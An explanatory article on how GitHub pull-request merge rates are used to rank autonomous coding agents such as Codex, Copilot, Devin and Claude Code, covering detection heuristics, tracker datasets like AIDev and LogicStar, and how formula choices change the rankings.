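# Pull-request merge rates as a public scorecard for autonomous coding agents

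## Pull requests, merges and the coding agents being scored

An autonomous coding agent is an AI system that takes a task written in ordinary language, edits a software project's code, runs the tests and returns a finished change. On GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code, that change usually arrives as a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that the project can discuss, test, and then merge or close. Someone with write access, or an automatic rule, merges the pull request by adding its changes to the project's code. The merge rate is the share of pull requests in a stated set that were merged. Research papers often call it the acceptance rate.

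Since 2025, public dashboards have ranked coding agents by merge rate, researchers have built datasets around it, and companies have quoted it for their own products. A merge can be evidence that a working programmer judged the code good enough to keep. The strength of that evidence depends on what happened between the task and the merge, which GitHub mostly leaves to each project.

### One pull request from task to merge

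*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), the paper behind a public dataset of agent pull requests, gives an example with GitHub Copilot. A developer assigns the agent an issue, which is a written bug report or request. Copilot writes a patch and opens a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer comments on the code, and Copilot replies and adds a correction. Li and colleagues note that not every agent can respond to review comments. When an agent can't, a person has to make the correction or give up on the change.

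The agent works on a branch, a version of the code separate from the project's main one, and saves its edits there in batches called commits. A pull request is a request to merge that branch into the main code. Any later commits to the branch become part of the same pull request, whoever writes them. The merged code can therefore differ noticeably from what the agent first proposed, and a merge credited to the agent may include a reviewer's fixes.

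A pull request can start as a draft, GitHub's label for unfinished work. According to GitHub's *Introducing draft pull requests*, drafts can't be merged, and GitHub doesn't notify code owners, the people a project lists as responsible for particular files, while a pull request is a draft. Once the author or anyone with write permission marks the draft as ready for review, GitHub asks the code owners to review it, according to *Changing the stage of a pull request*. Coding agents differ in how early they open a pull request, which matters a good deal when comparing their merge rates.

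New code normally triggers automatic tests, a practice called continuous integration (CI). According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, typical checks look for leftover to-do notes, tidy the formatting, and test whether the new code breaks existing functions or fails to work with the programs around it. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* also lists scans for security vulnerabilities. Which checks run, and how many, depends on what the project has set up.

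A reviewer can comment on particular lines, approve the pull request or request changes. Eventually someone merges it or closes it without merging, or it stays open. It is settled once merged or closed. A pull request may be closed for reasons other than its quality. For example, a developer who asked for the same change twice may close one version because the other was merged first.

### Who has to agree

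Often nobody except the person who wants a change has to agree to merging it. Anyone with push access, meaning permission to write to the repository (the project's store of code), can complete a merge, by default at any time unless the branch conflicts with the code it is joining. GitHub's *Merging a pull request*, a manual page for an edition that GitHub retired in 2024, gives this rule. GitHub's current manual page, *About protected branches*, gives the same rule for projects that have not made tests compulsory.

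An administrator can tighten this by requiring one or more approving reviews, passing tests, the resolution of every comment, or all of these. But each requirement is off until someone switches it on. By default, the requirements do not apply to administrators, so a project's owner can merge without meeting them. A required test also counts as passed if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". An approval remains valid after later commits unless the project has chosen to dismiss stale approvals, so an agent can add code after the reviewer has approved and the pull request can still be merged.

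GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically. With auto-merge on, it does this as soon as the pull request has all the required reviews and has passed all the required tests, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*. If a project requires tests but no reviews, code that passes the tests can be merged without anyone reading it. Busy projects may use a merge queue instead. Someone with write access adds the pull request to the queue, and GitHub tests it together with the newest code and the pull requests ahead of it, then merges it if the tests pass.

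GitHub's manual gives no figure for how many projects require a second person's approval, but the AIDev dataset offers a hint. It contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers. Because there are more repositories than developers, many of the repositories are probably one-person projects, with nobody else to approve a merge. Fewer than 4% of the pull requests went to repositories with more than 100 stars, the bookmarks that serve as a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. In a one-person project, the natural outcome is a self-merge, in which the person who opened the pull request or set the agent to work also merges it.

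Popular open-source projects get too many pull requests from strangers. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each user without write access can have open, or accept pull requests only from collaborators. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) describes both controls. They also affect merge rates, because a pull request blocked this way counts as neither merged nor refused.

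### The six agents on the scorecards

Public trackers mostly score the same six products.

- OpenAI Codex works on a copy of the repository in OpenAI's cloud and can open a pull request from there. It also comes as a program for the developer's own machine.
- GitHub Copilot's coding agent takes an issue on GitHub itself and answers with a pull request. It is separate from the older Copilot that completes lines as a programmer types. GitHub now calls it the Copilot cloud agent, and its use grew by 230% in a year, according to the Japanese technology site @IT.
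- Devin comes from the start-up Cognition, which presented it in 2024 as an AI software engineer. It has its own workspace in the cloud, and users can hand it tasks by chat message.
- Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its agents can work inside the editor under the user's eye or in the cloud in the background.
- Claude Code, from Anthropic, began as a tool for the command line on the developer's own machine. The developer is often at hand while it works and can ask it to commit the code and open the pull request.
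- Google Jules takes a task, draws up a plan and carries it out on a virtual machine in Google's cloud. Li and colleagues cover the other five agents and leave Jules out.

The agents differ widely in how many pull requests they open. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of agent-marked pull requests in public repositories, had weekly counts in late October 2026 of about 1.6 million for Claude Code, 334,000 for Codex, 128,000 for Cursor, 27,000 for Jules, 13,000 for Copilot's agent and 8,700 for Devin. Some of these counts, including Codex's, are estimates, but the gaps are so wide that the order of magnitude is safe. A merge rate for "AI agents" in general, calculated from that week's public pull requests, would mostly reflect Claude Code.

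### Why the merge became the score

Before 2025, people usually ranked coding agents by their benchmark scores. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, gives an agent old issues from real GitHub projects and runs tests on its patches. Li and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on agents still comes from benchmarks, controlled studies and small deployments. Within one week in May 2025, OpenAI, GitHub and Google each released an agent that could turn a task into a pull request on its own. Agents were soon opening thousands of pull requests a day.

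Anyone can count coding agents' pull requests, because GitHub displays the state of every pull request in a public repository and many agents leave a mark, such as an account name, a branch name or a line that credits the agent as co-author. To calculate a merge rate, a dashboard needs to do little more than search for these marks and divide one count by another. The outcome of each pull request also looks binary, since it is either merged or not. The tasks come from real projects where somebody wanted a bug fixed, and no answer key existed beforehand for a model to have seen in training.

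Researchers had long judged simpler software bots by how often projects accepted their pull requests. Many of these bots just update the outside code that a project relies on. In the earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, bots tended to have lower acceptance rates and to wear people out with notifications.

Each of these advantages has a drawback. Public data leave out private repositories, where companies do much of their work. The binary outcome omits pull requests that are still open, and those closed without merging may have been rejected for anything from bad code to a change of plan. The most serious problem is with the real tasks, which are not the same for every agent, as they would be in a benchmark. On GitHub, each agent's users choose its tasks, and the rules vary between their projects. A difference between two merge rates can therefore come from differences in users, tasks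 or project rules.

### How many pull requests agents now start

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October. The report's totals generally include private repositories as well as public ones, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). @IT reports that the September share amounted to 110 million pull requests, about six times the number in March. GitHub dates the surge to around June and mentions better models, better agent tools and more work running in the cloud, but doesn't attribute the rise to any one of them.

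DonanımHaber's earlier *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*, a Turkish article based on reporting by The Information, puts agent pull requests at about 4 million in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026. A sixth of 110 million is about 18 million, so the two March figures agree. If the two counts use similar definitions, agent pull requests grew roughly 27-fold in a year.

The 40% is a share of pull requests, not of code. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts a pull request as agent-started if a detectable agent produced its first draft, and treats the result as a minimum. About 87% of the agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, which is some evidence that tiny one-file edits don't inflate the total. None of these figures measures software quality.

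There are signs that the true number is well above this minimum. If 110 million was just over 40% of the September total, up to about 165 million pull requests had no detected agent. The same calculation for March gives about 90 million. People may have opened more pull requests themselves over those six months, but some of the increase could well have come from agents that GitHub failed to detect.

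Counts from other sources vary a lot:

| Source | Set of pull requests | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Public and private repositories | 17% agent-started in March 2026, over 40% in September |
| Amplifying | Sample from public repositories | 32.5% agent-marked, through 27 September 2026 |
| AI World | 1 million critical open-source repositories | 2% with an agent as co-author in October 2025, 10% in May 2026 |
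| Microsoft, via ETN | No definition given | From 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months |

The third row comes from AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) and the last from ETN's *Microsoftin data*, a Finnish article on a Microsoft report. The Microsoft count is so far below the others that it must cover a much narrower set. The lower share in critical open-source projects is easier to believe, since agents may well spread faster in new and personal repositories than in software that many other systems depend on.

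The private share matters most for anyone reading a scorecard. Amplifying's six weekly counts for public repositories add up to about 2.1 million, or roughly 9 million a month. GitHub's figure for September was 110 million. The methods and months differ, but a twelvefold gap is hard to explain unless most agent pull requests are in private repositories, which public dashboards can't count. The most widely circulated merge rates therefore cover only a minority of agent pull requests.

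Before leaning on any merge rate, a reader needs answers to five questions:

- Which pull requests does it cover? They may come from famous projects or from personal ones, and the count depends on how someone recognised the agent.
- What is the total divided by? It could be every pull request opened, only those marked ready, or only the settled ones.
- Who is the comparison? Another agent may have had easier tasks, and human contributors may have worked in other projects.
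- Who checked the code before the merge: a second person, the person who set the agent to work, or an automatic rule?
- What happened to the code later? It may still be in use a year on, or someone may have rewritten it within the week.

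## Finding the pull requests that agents wrote

GitHub doesn't record whether a person or an AI agent wrote a pull request, so trackers depend on the marks that agents leave. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) sorts these marks by whether they occur in a repository's files, in the author and co-author lines of commits, in branch names, or in labels. A file called CLAUDE.md, for instance, holds instructions for Claude Code, so somebody has probably used the agent in that project. But the file doesn't show which pull requests the agent wrote, so calculating a merge rate requires marks on the pull requests or their commits.

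### From a search query to a count

PRarena is a public leaderboard that Albert Avetisian runs from a GitHub repository. A script in the repository searches GitHub every three hours, as Willison explains in *aavetis/PRarena* (2025). For each agent, the script counts the pull requests that match a search term and how many of those were merged, then updates the chart. Nobody opens the pull requests to check who wrote them. PRarena also counts ready pull requests separately, which affects its merge rates.

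AIDev adapted PRarena's queries but keeps a record of every pull request it finds, including the title, description, dates and outcome. For the first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) wrote their own query for Claude Code, gave each agent a start date to exclude unrelated older pull requests, and added a check on the author's name for Copilot.

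| Agent | What AIDev looks for | Collected from |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch name starting with `codex/` | 16 May 2025 |
| Copilot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`, and "copilot" as the author's login | 1 January 2025 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with `cursor/` | 1 January 2025 |
| Devin | The bot account `devin-ai-integration[bot]` as author | 24 December 2024 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 |

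### What each mark misses and wrongly catches

Anyone can choose a branch name, so a person's pull request is counted as Codex's if its branch name starts with `codex/`. This probably matters little, because Codex opened so many pull requests and AIDev excludes those from before Codex's release. The bigger problem is the Codex pull requests that the branch rule misses. Codex's command-line program works under the developer's own identity, so a pull request made with it may have no mark at all. Codex's cloud service also seems to mark its pull requests inconsistently. On 20 October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.3 million matches for the label "codex" but only 2.1 million for the branch name. If most of those labels were on pull requests, the branch rule missed a noticeable number of them.

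False matches are more likely for Cursor because "cursor" is an ordinary programming word. A programmer might name a branch after the pointer on a screen or the tool for stepping through database results, and AIDev has no second check for Cursor. AIDev also misses most use of Cursor, because developers who use its agent inside the editor usually commit the code under their own names. Only the background agents in the cloud reliably mark their pull requests.

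Copilot's second check is useful because AIDev's search starts in January 2025, but GitHub didn't release the agent until May. Without the check, any earlier branch that a person named `copilot/` would count as the agent's work. The rule leaves out the older Copilot that works in an editor, so the figure doesn't cover the Copilot most programmers know.

Devin's bot account is the most reliable of the five marks. A developer can't easily open a pull request under Devin's name by accident, so false matches should be rare. The search will still miss pull requests that Devin wrote but a person opened. This gap can be large, as it is for Google Jules. On 1 October 2025, Willison searched for pull requests opened by Jules's bot account and found 35,400. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard built by researchers from ETH Zurich, instead counts pull requests whose first commit was authored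 by Jules. Its table, which probably dates from the middle of the same month, lists 237,311. The most likely explanation is that most Jules users opened the pull request from their own account. Devin's users may behave differently, but a search by account alone can't show whether they do.

Claude Code is the hardest of the five to count. AIDev searches for the credit line in a pull request's description, but Claude Code often leaves it in the commit messages. Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's no-reply address in October 2025. AIDev's query misses a pull request made up of such commits unless its description also includes the credit line.

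Other searches for Claude Code give very different totals:

| Search | Date | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| "Generated with Claude Code" in the description (Willison) | 1 October 2025 | 146,000 |
| Branch name starting with `claude/` (Robbes and colleagues) | 20 October 2025 | 20,700 |

The count for a single month changes sevenfold depending on which mark identifies the agent's pull requests. Neither mark gives a random sample of the agent's work. A branch name starting with `claude/` may indicate a task that the agent did on its own in the cloud, whereas the phrase in the description probably also covers work the agent did with a developer. The two groups could easily have different merge rates.

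The text search can also catch too much. It matches pull requests that only discuss the credit line, such as one that removes it from a project's history. It may more often match one where the developer wrote most of the change and asked Claude Code to finish it. The credit line is the same whether the agent wrote ten lines or the whole change, but an agent pull request is supposed to be entirely or mostly the agent's work.

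### Agent work that looks human

Users can switch the credit line off, and some projects use a squash merge, which combines all the commits on a branch into one and can remove the agent's name from the code's history. Amplifying's *Methodology* lists both among the reasons why its counts are minimums. It also lists 12 of the 34 agents Amplifying tracks as working through the developer's account and leaving no public mark that Amplifying can detect. One of these is Windsurf, a code editor from the company behind Devin. Windsurf has a count of zero even though it has paying customers.

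The marks also change over time. Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). It then signed roughly a million a month through the spring, and later switched to another format. A chart of signed commits would overstate the growth in Cursor's use that spring, because much of the increase came from the change in labelling.

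False matches seem to be less common. Robbes and colleagues applied 196 detection rules to 128,018 established GitHub projects for *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how many projects use coding agents. According to Amplifying, the study's manual check found that between 0.25% and 2% of matches were wrong, depending on the type of mark. But Robbes and colleagues chose rules that produce few false matches, so the error rate for AIDev's five queries could be higher. There is no comparable figure for misses. Measuring them would require a complete list of agent pull requests, and each agent's maker has, at best, the list for its own product.

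Missing pull requests distort a merge rate if maintainers merge them more or less often than the ones that trackers find, and there are reasons to think they do. A developer might hide the agent's involvement because the project's maintainers dislike AI code, or drop the credit line after rewriting so much of the code that it no longer feels like the agent's. Those two groups probably have different merge rates, and it isn't clear which is larger.

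Undetected agent pull requests also end up in the human comparison group. LogicStar classes every pull request as "Human" if it matches no known agent or bot. For AIDev's first version, Li and colleagues drew a comparison group of 6,628 human pull requests from the same popular projects and left out those by coding agents, but they could leave out only the agents they had recognised. As unmarked agent work grows, a "human" merge rate measured this way will include more pull requests written by agents.

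### AIDev's two versions

The first version of AIDev contains 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories and 47,303 developers, collected up to 22 June 2025. Codex had been available for five weeks by then, and it already accounted for 90% of them. The dataset's subset of popular projects, AIDev-Pop, required at least 500 stars and looks completely different:

| Agent | Full dataset | AIDev-Pop | Repositories in AIDev-Pop |
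|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 411,621 | 2,686 | 467 |
| Devin | 24,893 | 2,729 | 130 |
| Copilot | 16,531 | 1,462 | 215 |
| Cursor | 1,981 | 144 | 52 |
| Claude Code | 1,509 | 101 | 61 |
| Total | 456,535 | 7,122 | 856 |

Fewer than 1 in 150 Codex pull requests went to a popular project, compared with about 1 in 9 of Devin's. An overall merge rate for the full dataset is therefore almost the same as Codex's rate in small projects. In AIDev-Pop, Devin and Codex have about equal weight. All the case studies in the 2025 paper use AIDev-Pop, so they cover less than 2% of the pull requests in the headline figure.

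The samples for Claude Code and Cursor are too small for fine comparisons. If projects merged 80% of Claude Code's 101 pull requests, the 95% margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Devin's pull requests come from only 130 repositories, an average of 21 per repository, so the habits of a few busy projects could shift its merge rate considerably.

The small count for Claude Code is also a poor measure of how much people used it. AgentPack, a separate dataset of 1.87 million code edits from April to October 2025, has 1.07 million edits from Claude Code and 670,000 from Codex, according to Amplifying, even though Codex had far more pull requests. Codex's cloud service delivers its work as pull requests with a recognisable branch name. Claude Code did much of its work on developers' own machines, where a task can end in a commit without a pull request.

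The second version has 932,791 pull requests and runs to 1 August 2025, so the dataset doubled in size in 40 days. Li and colleagues also lowered the threshold for popular projects to more than 100 stars, and this subset has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories. Results for "popular projects" may therefore differ between the two versions even if the agents did not change.

Only the subset has the detail needed to study reviews. It includes 28,875 review verdicts, 19,450 comments on particular lines, the commits, and a history of events for each pull request. A GPT model also labeled each pull request by type of task, such as a bug fix or documentation. The other 96% of the dataset has only basic records, so a researcher would have to download the other details from GitHub, if they are still there.

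### Papers from 2026 with data from 2025

The second version became the dataset that many research teams study for the 2026 Mining Challenge of the Mining Software Repositories conference. For example, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) analysed 24,014 merged pull requests from it in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. Their paper came out in January 2026, but the newest pull request in it dates from summer 2025. The dataset covers Codex for only the first eleven weeks after its release.

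Amplifying counted about 7,700 Claude Code pull requests a week in September 2025, 18,800 a week in December and 1.9 million a week in late November 2026. The agents' makers have also since replaced the models inside them, some more than once. So a merge rate from a 2026 paper based on AIDev is a fair historical figure for the summer of 2025, when many users were trying Codex for the first time, but it is weak evidence of how any agent on sale now performs.

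Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. If five papers from the challenge report similar merge rates, the agreement mostly shows that the teams read the same table correctly. An independent check would need pull requests from another period or another method of detecting which ones agents wrote.

### Exact counts and estimates in the newer trackers

LogicStar's dashboard collects all public pull requests created since 15 May 2025 and applies its rules to each one, instead of relying on GitHub's search. Its totals therefore include every pull request that its rules match. *Show HN* (mnmueller, 2025), a forum post by one of the dashboard's makers, reports that it had collected more than ten million pull requests by July 2025. Agents had written about 7% of them overall but only 1–2% in popular repositories. The dashboard covers ten agents, including Jules and several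 smaller ones that AIDev leaves out, and calculates merge rates from closed pull requests only.

For Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin, LogicStar's rules are close to AIDev's, except that LogicStar doesn't check the author's login for Copilot. For Claude Code, it accepts either a first commit by "claude" or a branch name starting with `claude/`. Those marks miss many pull requests, so even with a complete collection LogicStar found just 17,009, compared with the 146,000 that Willison found by searching descriptions.

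Amplifying searches GitHub every day and states which of its figures are exact. Copilot's agent, Devin and Jules act through their own bots or workflows, so it counts them exactly. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are estimates from credit lines or other public signs. At a scale of millions, the estimates based on credit lines can swing by 30–40% from one measurement to the next, although Amplifying considers the ranking of the agents solid. Its weekly counts for 2026 come from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* for June, its Agent Trends page for October and its market report for November:

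| Agent | Type of count | Early June | Late October | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Estimate | 455,000 | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Codex | Estimate | 125,000 | 334,000 | 286,000 |
| Cursor | Estimate | 28,462 | 128,000 | 107,000 |
| Jules | Exact | 56,720 | 27,021 | 9 |
| Copilot's agent | Exact | 16,869 | 12,966 | 170 |
| Devin | Exact | 8,291 | 8,709 | 14,774 |

Claude Code's lead is far too large for a 40% error to overturn. Two of the table's exact counts changed strangely between late October and late November, when Jules fell from 27,021 pull requests a week to 9 and Copilot's agent fell from 12,966 to 170. Amplifying's text calls Jules a "quiet riser" despite this drop. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real because the count is exact, but its text describes a halving since the previous December, which doesn't fit a 99% fall in four weeks. That description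 was probably written for older data.

Something probably changed in the bots' marks or in how Amplifying searches for them, since the users of two products from different companies are unlikely to have all left in the same month. Codex also seemed to vanish briefly in November 2025, when an earlier mark stopped working, until Amplifying found a replacement. "Exact" here means that the count has no estimation error, but it can still miss an agent's work if the search no longer finds it.

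The all-time totals need similar caution. The market report dated December 2026 gives Claude Code 4.2 million pull requests, the same number that Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* showed in August, and the totals for the other five agents hadn't changed either. At 1.9 million a week, Claude Code would add another 4.2 million in less than three weeks. The weekly series is the better guide, but outsiders can't fully check it because Amplifying, unlike PRarena, AIDev and LogicStar, doesn't publish its exact search queries.

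### Which trackers are still current

PRarena was still active in December 2025, when SourcePulse's profile of the project, *PRarena*, listed a change from the day before. Because PRarena's script runs every three hours, a recent change mainly shows that the script works, not that anyone has checked whether the queries still find the right pull requests. It is uncertain whether PRarena has remained active since then.

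LogicStar promises hourly updates on its page, but they seem to have stopped around mid-October 2025. In May 2026 the page still showed 2,079,554 pull requests for Codex, 320,077 for Copilot and 204,823 for Cursor. All three counts are slightly below those Robbes and colleagues found on GitHub on 20 October 2025, and by August 2026 Amplifying's count for Codex was 5.1 million.

Li and colleagues called AIDev a "living resource" in 2025, and they extended it once. The version in their 2026 paper, which the challenge papers also use, still has data only up to 1 August 2025.

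## Calculating a merge rate

Once a tracker has a list of an agent's pull requests, counting the merged ones is easy because GitHub records the time of every merge. Choosing what to divide that count by is harder, because researchers disagree about whether to include drafts and pull requests that have waited weeks for an answer. For some agents, this choice alone changes the merge rate by more than 15 percentage points.

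The figures below illustrate the calculation. Most come from 2025, so they are no guide to how the agents rank today.

### Four formulas

| Formula | Open drafts | Other open pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged ÷ all opened | Count as not merged | Count as not merged |
| Merged ÷ ready | Left out | Count as not merged |
| Merged ÷ settled | Left out | Left out |
| Merged within a fixed time ÷ all opened | Count as not merged once the time is up | Count as not merged once the time is up |

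The first formula is the simplest. Willison used it in October 2025, when he found that 152,000 of 247,000 pull requests from Copilot's agent (61.5%) had been merged. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), a study of agent and human pull requests in AIDev, also labels every pull request without a merge time as "not merged". A still-open pull request submitted an hour before data collection therefore gets the same label as one that a maintainer refused.

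PRarena publishes this rate alongside a second one based on ready pull requests. Because GitHub doesn't let anyone merge a draft, both rates have the same numerator, and the ready rate is never lower. The difference matters most for Copilot. According to LogicStar, Copilot opens a draft without asking first, whereas Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the work. If a developer dislikes what Codex wrote, there may never be a pull request, in which case none of the four formulas counts the failed attempt. A failed Copilot attempt leaves a draft behind, which lowers the first rate but not the second. Leaving out drafts therefore makes the two agents easier to compare, but it also hides some of Copilot's failures.

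LogicStar divides by settled pull requests because, it says, open ones are "either still under review or forgotten, neither of which indicates success or failure". *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also excludes open pull requests, as still under development. Excluding them is reasonable for a pull request opened yesterday, but less convincing for one that has been open for three months, since a maintainer who doesn't want a change may ignore it.

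Reading "closed" as "rejected" can also produce a wrong merge rate, because GitHub closes a pull request when someone merges it. LogicStar's 258,260 closed Copilot pull requests include the 199,988 merged ones, so the rate is 77.4%. A reader who thought the closed ones were all rejected would add the two numbers to get the total and calculate a rate of 43.6%. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) avoids the problem by using GitHub's timestamps. It classes a pull request as merged if it has a merge time, closed without merging if it has only a closing time, and open if it has neither.

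The fourth formula sets a deadline for merging. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, uses 30 days in *2026软件工程基准报告*, its 2026 benchmark report, and says its findings also hold for shorter limits such as seven days. GitHub's Octoverse uses two weeks. A deadline gives every pull request the same amount of time, and a month's rate stops changing once the deadline has passed for all of that month's pull requests. However, nobody can calculate the rate until then, and under a 30-day limit a merge on day 31 counts as a failure, so projects that review slowly will look worse than they are.

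### Why recent pull requests lower the rate

Suppose that maintainers eventually merge 80 of every 100 pull requests from an agent, 60 in the week they were opened and 20 in the week after. If the agent opens the same number every week for ten weeks, the first formula gives 78% at the end. If the number doubles every week, about half of the pull requests come from the last week, and the rate is 70%. Maintainers treated the pull requests the same way in both cases, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from growth.

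AIDev's first version is closer to the second case, since Codex had been available for only five weeks when data collection ended. The effect is larger for agents whose pull requests take longer to merge. In Li and colleagues' data on popular projects, the median time to merge was 18 minutes for Codex and 17.2 hours for Copilot. Some pull requests take far longer than the median. In the later version of AIDev, Nachuma and Zibran found that settled Codex pull requests took a median of less than an hour but an average of about 19 hours. The averages for Copilot and Devin were above 80 hours.

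Dividing by settled pull requests doesn't completely fix this, because merges and rejections happen at different speeds. In the first version, the median time for human pull requests was 3.9 hours to merge and 27.6 hours to reject, while for Copilot's it was 17.2 hours to merge and 4.6 hours to reject. A settled rate calculated a few hours after a batch is opened would therefore be too high for people and too low for Copilot. With either formula, the best remedy is to wait before calculating the rate.

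Amplifying does this for its current figures. *GitHub Copilot*, its October 2026 profile of the agent, gives a merge rate of 68.2%, or 78,769 of 115,560 pull requests from the eight weeks up to 4 October. Amplifying calls these "settled weeks", but some of the pull requests may still be open, so this is the first formula with the newest pull requests removed. Amplifying calculated the rate about ten days after the period ended, so the pull requests had between ten days and about ten weeks to merge. The difference in time probably has little effect on the rate, because the median merge in Amplifying's sample of 120 Copilot pull requests took 33 minutes.

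### One dataset, two rankings

In the first AIDev paper, Li and colleagues report the shares of pull requests that were merged and rejected in projects with at least 500 stars, which is enough to compare two formulas on the same pull requests. The last two columns in the table below are calculated from those shares. The open share is what remains after subtracting the merged and rejected shares from 100%, and the settled rate is the merged share divided by the sum of the merged and rejected shares.

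| Author | Merged | Rejected | Still open (arithmetic) | Merged ÷ settled (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 70.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

Copilot ranks last among the agents under the first formula, more than ten points behind Devin. Excluding open pull requests moves Copilot above Devin and Cursor above Claude Code. Devin's rate hardly changes because almost all of its pull requests had already been merged or closed. Codex remains first among the agents, and the gap between its rate and the human rate shrinks from 11.5 points to 7.3.

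Dividing by all opened pull requests counts those still open as failures, whereas dividing by settled pull requests assumes that maintainers will merge the open ones at the same rate as the settled ones. Copilot's final share could be anywhere from 38.2%, if maintainers merge none of its open pull requests, to 67.9%, if they merge them all. Devin's could only be between 48.9% and 51.6%. Copilot would therefore finish ahead of Devin if maintainers merged about 45% or more of its open pull requests, even if they also merged all of Devin's. A later check of the same pull requests could show how many they merged.

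The order also changes in LogicStar's much larger collection, which covers public projects of every size. Cursor leads Copilot by 83.7% to 77.4% under LogicStar's formula, but Copilot leads by 62.5% to 55.0% when the same merges are divided by all pull requests opened (calculated here). About 34% of Cursor's pull requests were still open, compared with 19% of Copilot's.

Publishing all three shares (merged, closed without merging and open) is therefore more useful than publishing any single rate, because readers can calculate whichever version they need and see how much depends on the open pull requests. Nachuma and Zibran report all three for projects with more than 100 stars in the later version of AIDev: 71.5% merged, 21.6% closed without merging and 6.9% open. Because so few are open overall, excluding them raises the combined merge rate by only about five points, to 76.8%. But there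 are large differences between the agents, and Copilot had a notably higher open share than the others.

### Copilot at 38%, 45% and 68%

Papers based on AIDev report very different merge rates for Copilot, even though their pull requests all come from the same period of less than three months. The table also includes two rates from wider searches of GitHub.

| Source | Copilot pull requests | Calculation | Rate |
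|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,462, at least 500 stars | Merged ÷ all opened | 38.2% |
| Nachuma and Zibran | 4,970, more than 100 stars | Merged ÷ all opened | 43.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 4,953 of the same | Average of the rates for ten task types | 45% |
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,194 of the same | Merged ÷ settled, after filtering | 68.0% |
| Willison | 247,000 on public GitHub | Merged ÷ all opened | 61.5% |
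| LogicStar | 258,260 settled, on public GitHub | Merged ÷ settled | 77.4% |

The 38.2% and 43.0% merge rates use the same formula. The later version of AIDev includes less popular projects and almost six more weeks of data, and either could have raised the rate.

The 45% comes from Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. They divided merged pull requests by submitted ones for each of ten task types, then took the unweighted average of the ten rates. Copilot's 15 pull requests for code style therefore count as much as its 1,993 for bug fixes. Weighting each type by its number of pull requests gives 43.0% (calculated here), the same rate Nachuma and Zibran found.

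Averaging over task types changes Copilot's figure by only two points, but it raises Claude Code's from about 59% to 66%. Claude Code's average gives three pull requests for performance improvements the same weight as 250 for new features. Such an average can help estimate how an agent would do on an even mix of work, but readers could easily mistake it for the share of the agent's pull requests that were merged.

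Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, calculate a merge rate of 68.0% from a filtered set of 7,156 pull requests. They started with the same 33,596 pull requests and kept only the settled ones in projects under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, two common licences that allow almost any reuse of the code. They also wanted to be sure that somebody had evaluated the code, which is sensible, so they required at least one review or comment from someone other than the pull request's creator before it was closed.

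The filter affects the agents unevenly, keeping 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's. Copilot's merge rate rises from 43.0% to 68.0%, while Codex's falls from 82.6% to 77.9%, so the gap between them shrinks from about 40 percentage points to 10. This is probably because the filter removes different outcomes for each agent. It drops Copilot's open pull requests and probably many drafts that people abandoned without comment, whereas the Codex pull requests it drops include a great many that people merged without comment. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests.

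"Someone other than the creator" also means different things for different agents. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so a comment from the developer who assigned the task counts. If a developer opens an agent's pull request from a personal account, that developer's comment doesn't count. A Copilot pull request can therefore pass the filter even if nobody besides the developer who assigned the task looked at the code.

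Raising the popularity threshold also lowers the merge rate substantially. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) keeps only AIDev's closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Of those 11,048 pull requests, 6,774 (61.3%) were merged, compared with a settled rate of 76.8% for projects with more than 100 stars. Some of the drop may come from stricter maintainers, and some probably comes from a change in the mix of agents, because Codex has the highest merge rate and does relatively little of its work in the most popular projects.

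Pinna and colleagues report a 68.0% merge rate for Copilot in summer 2025, and Amplifying reports 68.2% for autumn 2026. The agreement is a coincidence and doesn't show that Copilot's merge rate stayed level for a year, because the first figure covers a filtered set of pull requests from popular projects and the second covers public projects of every size.

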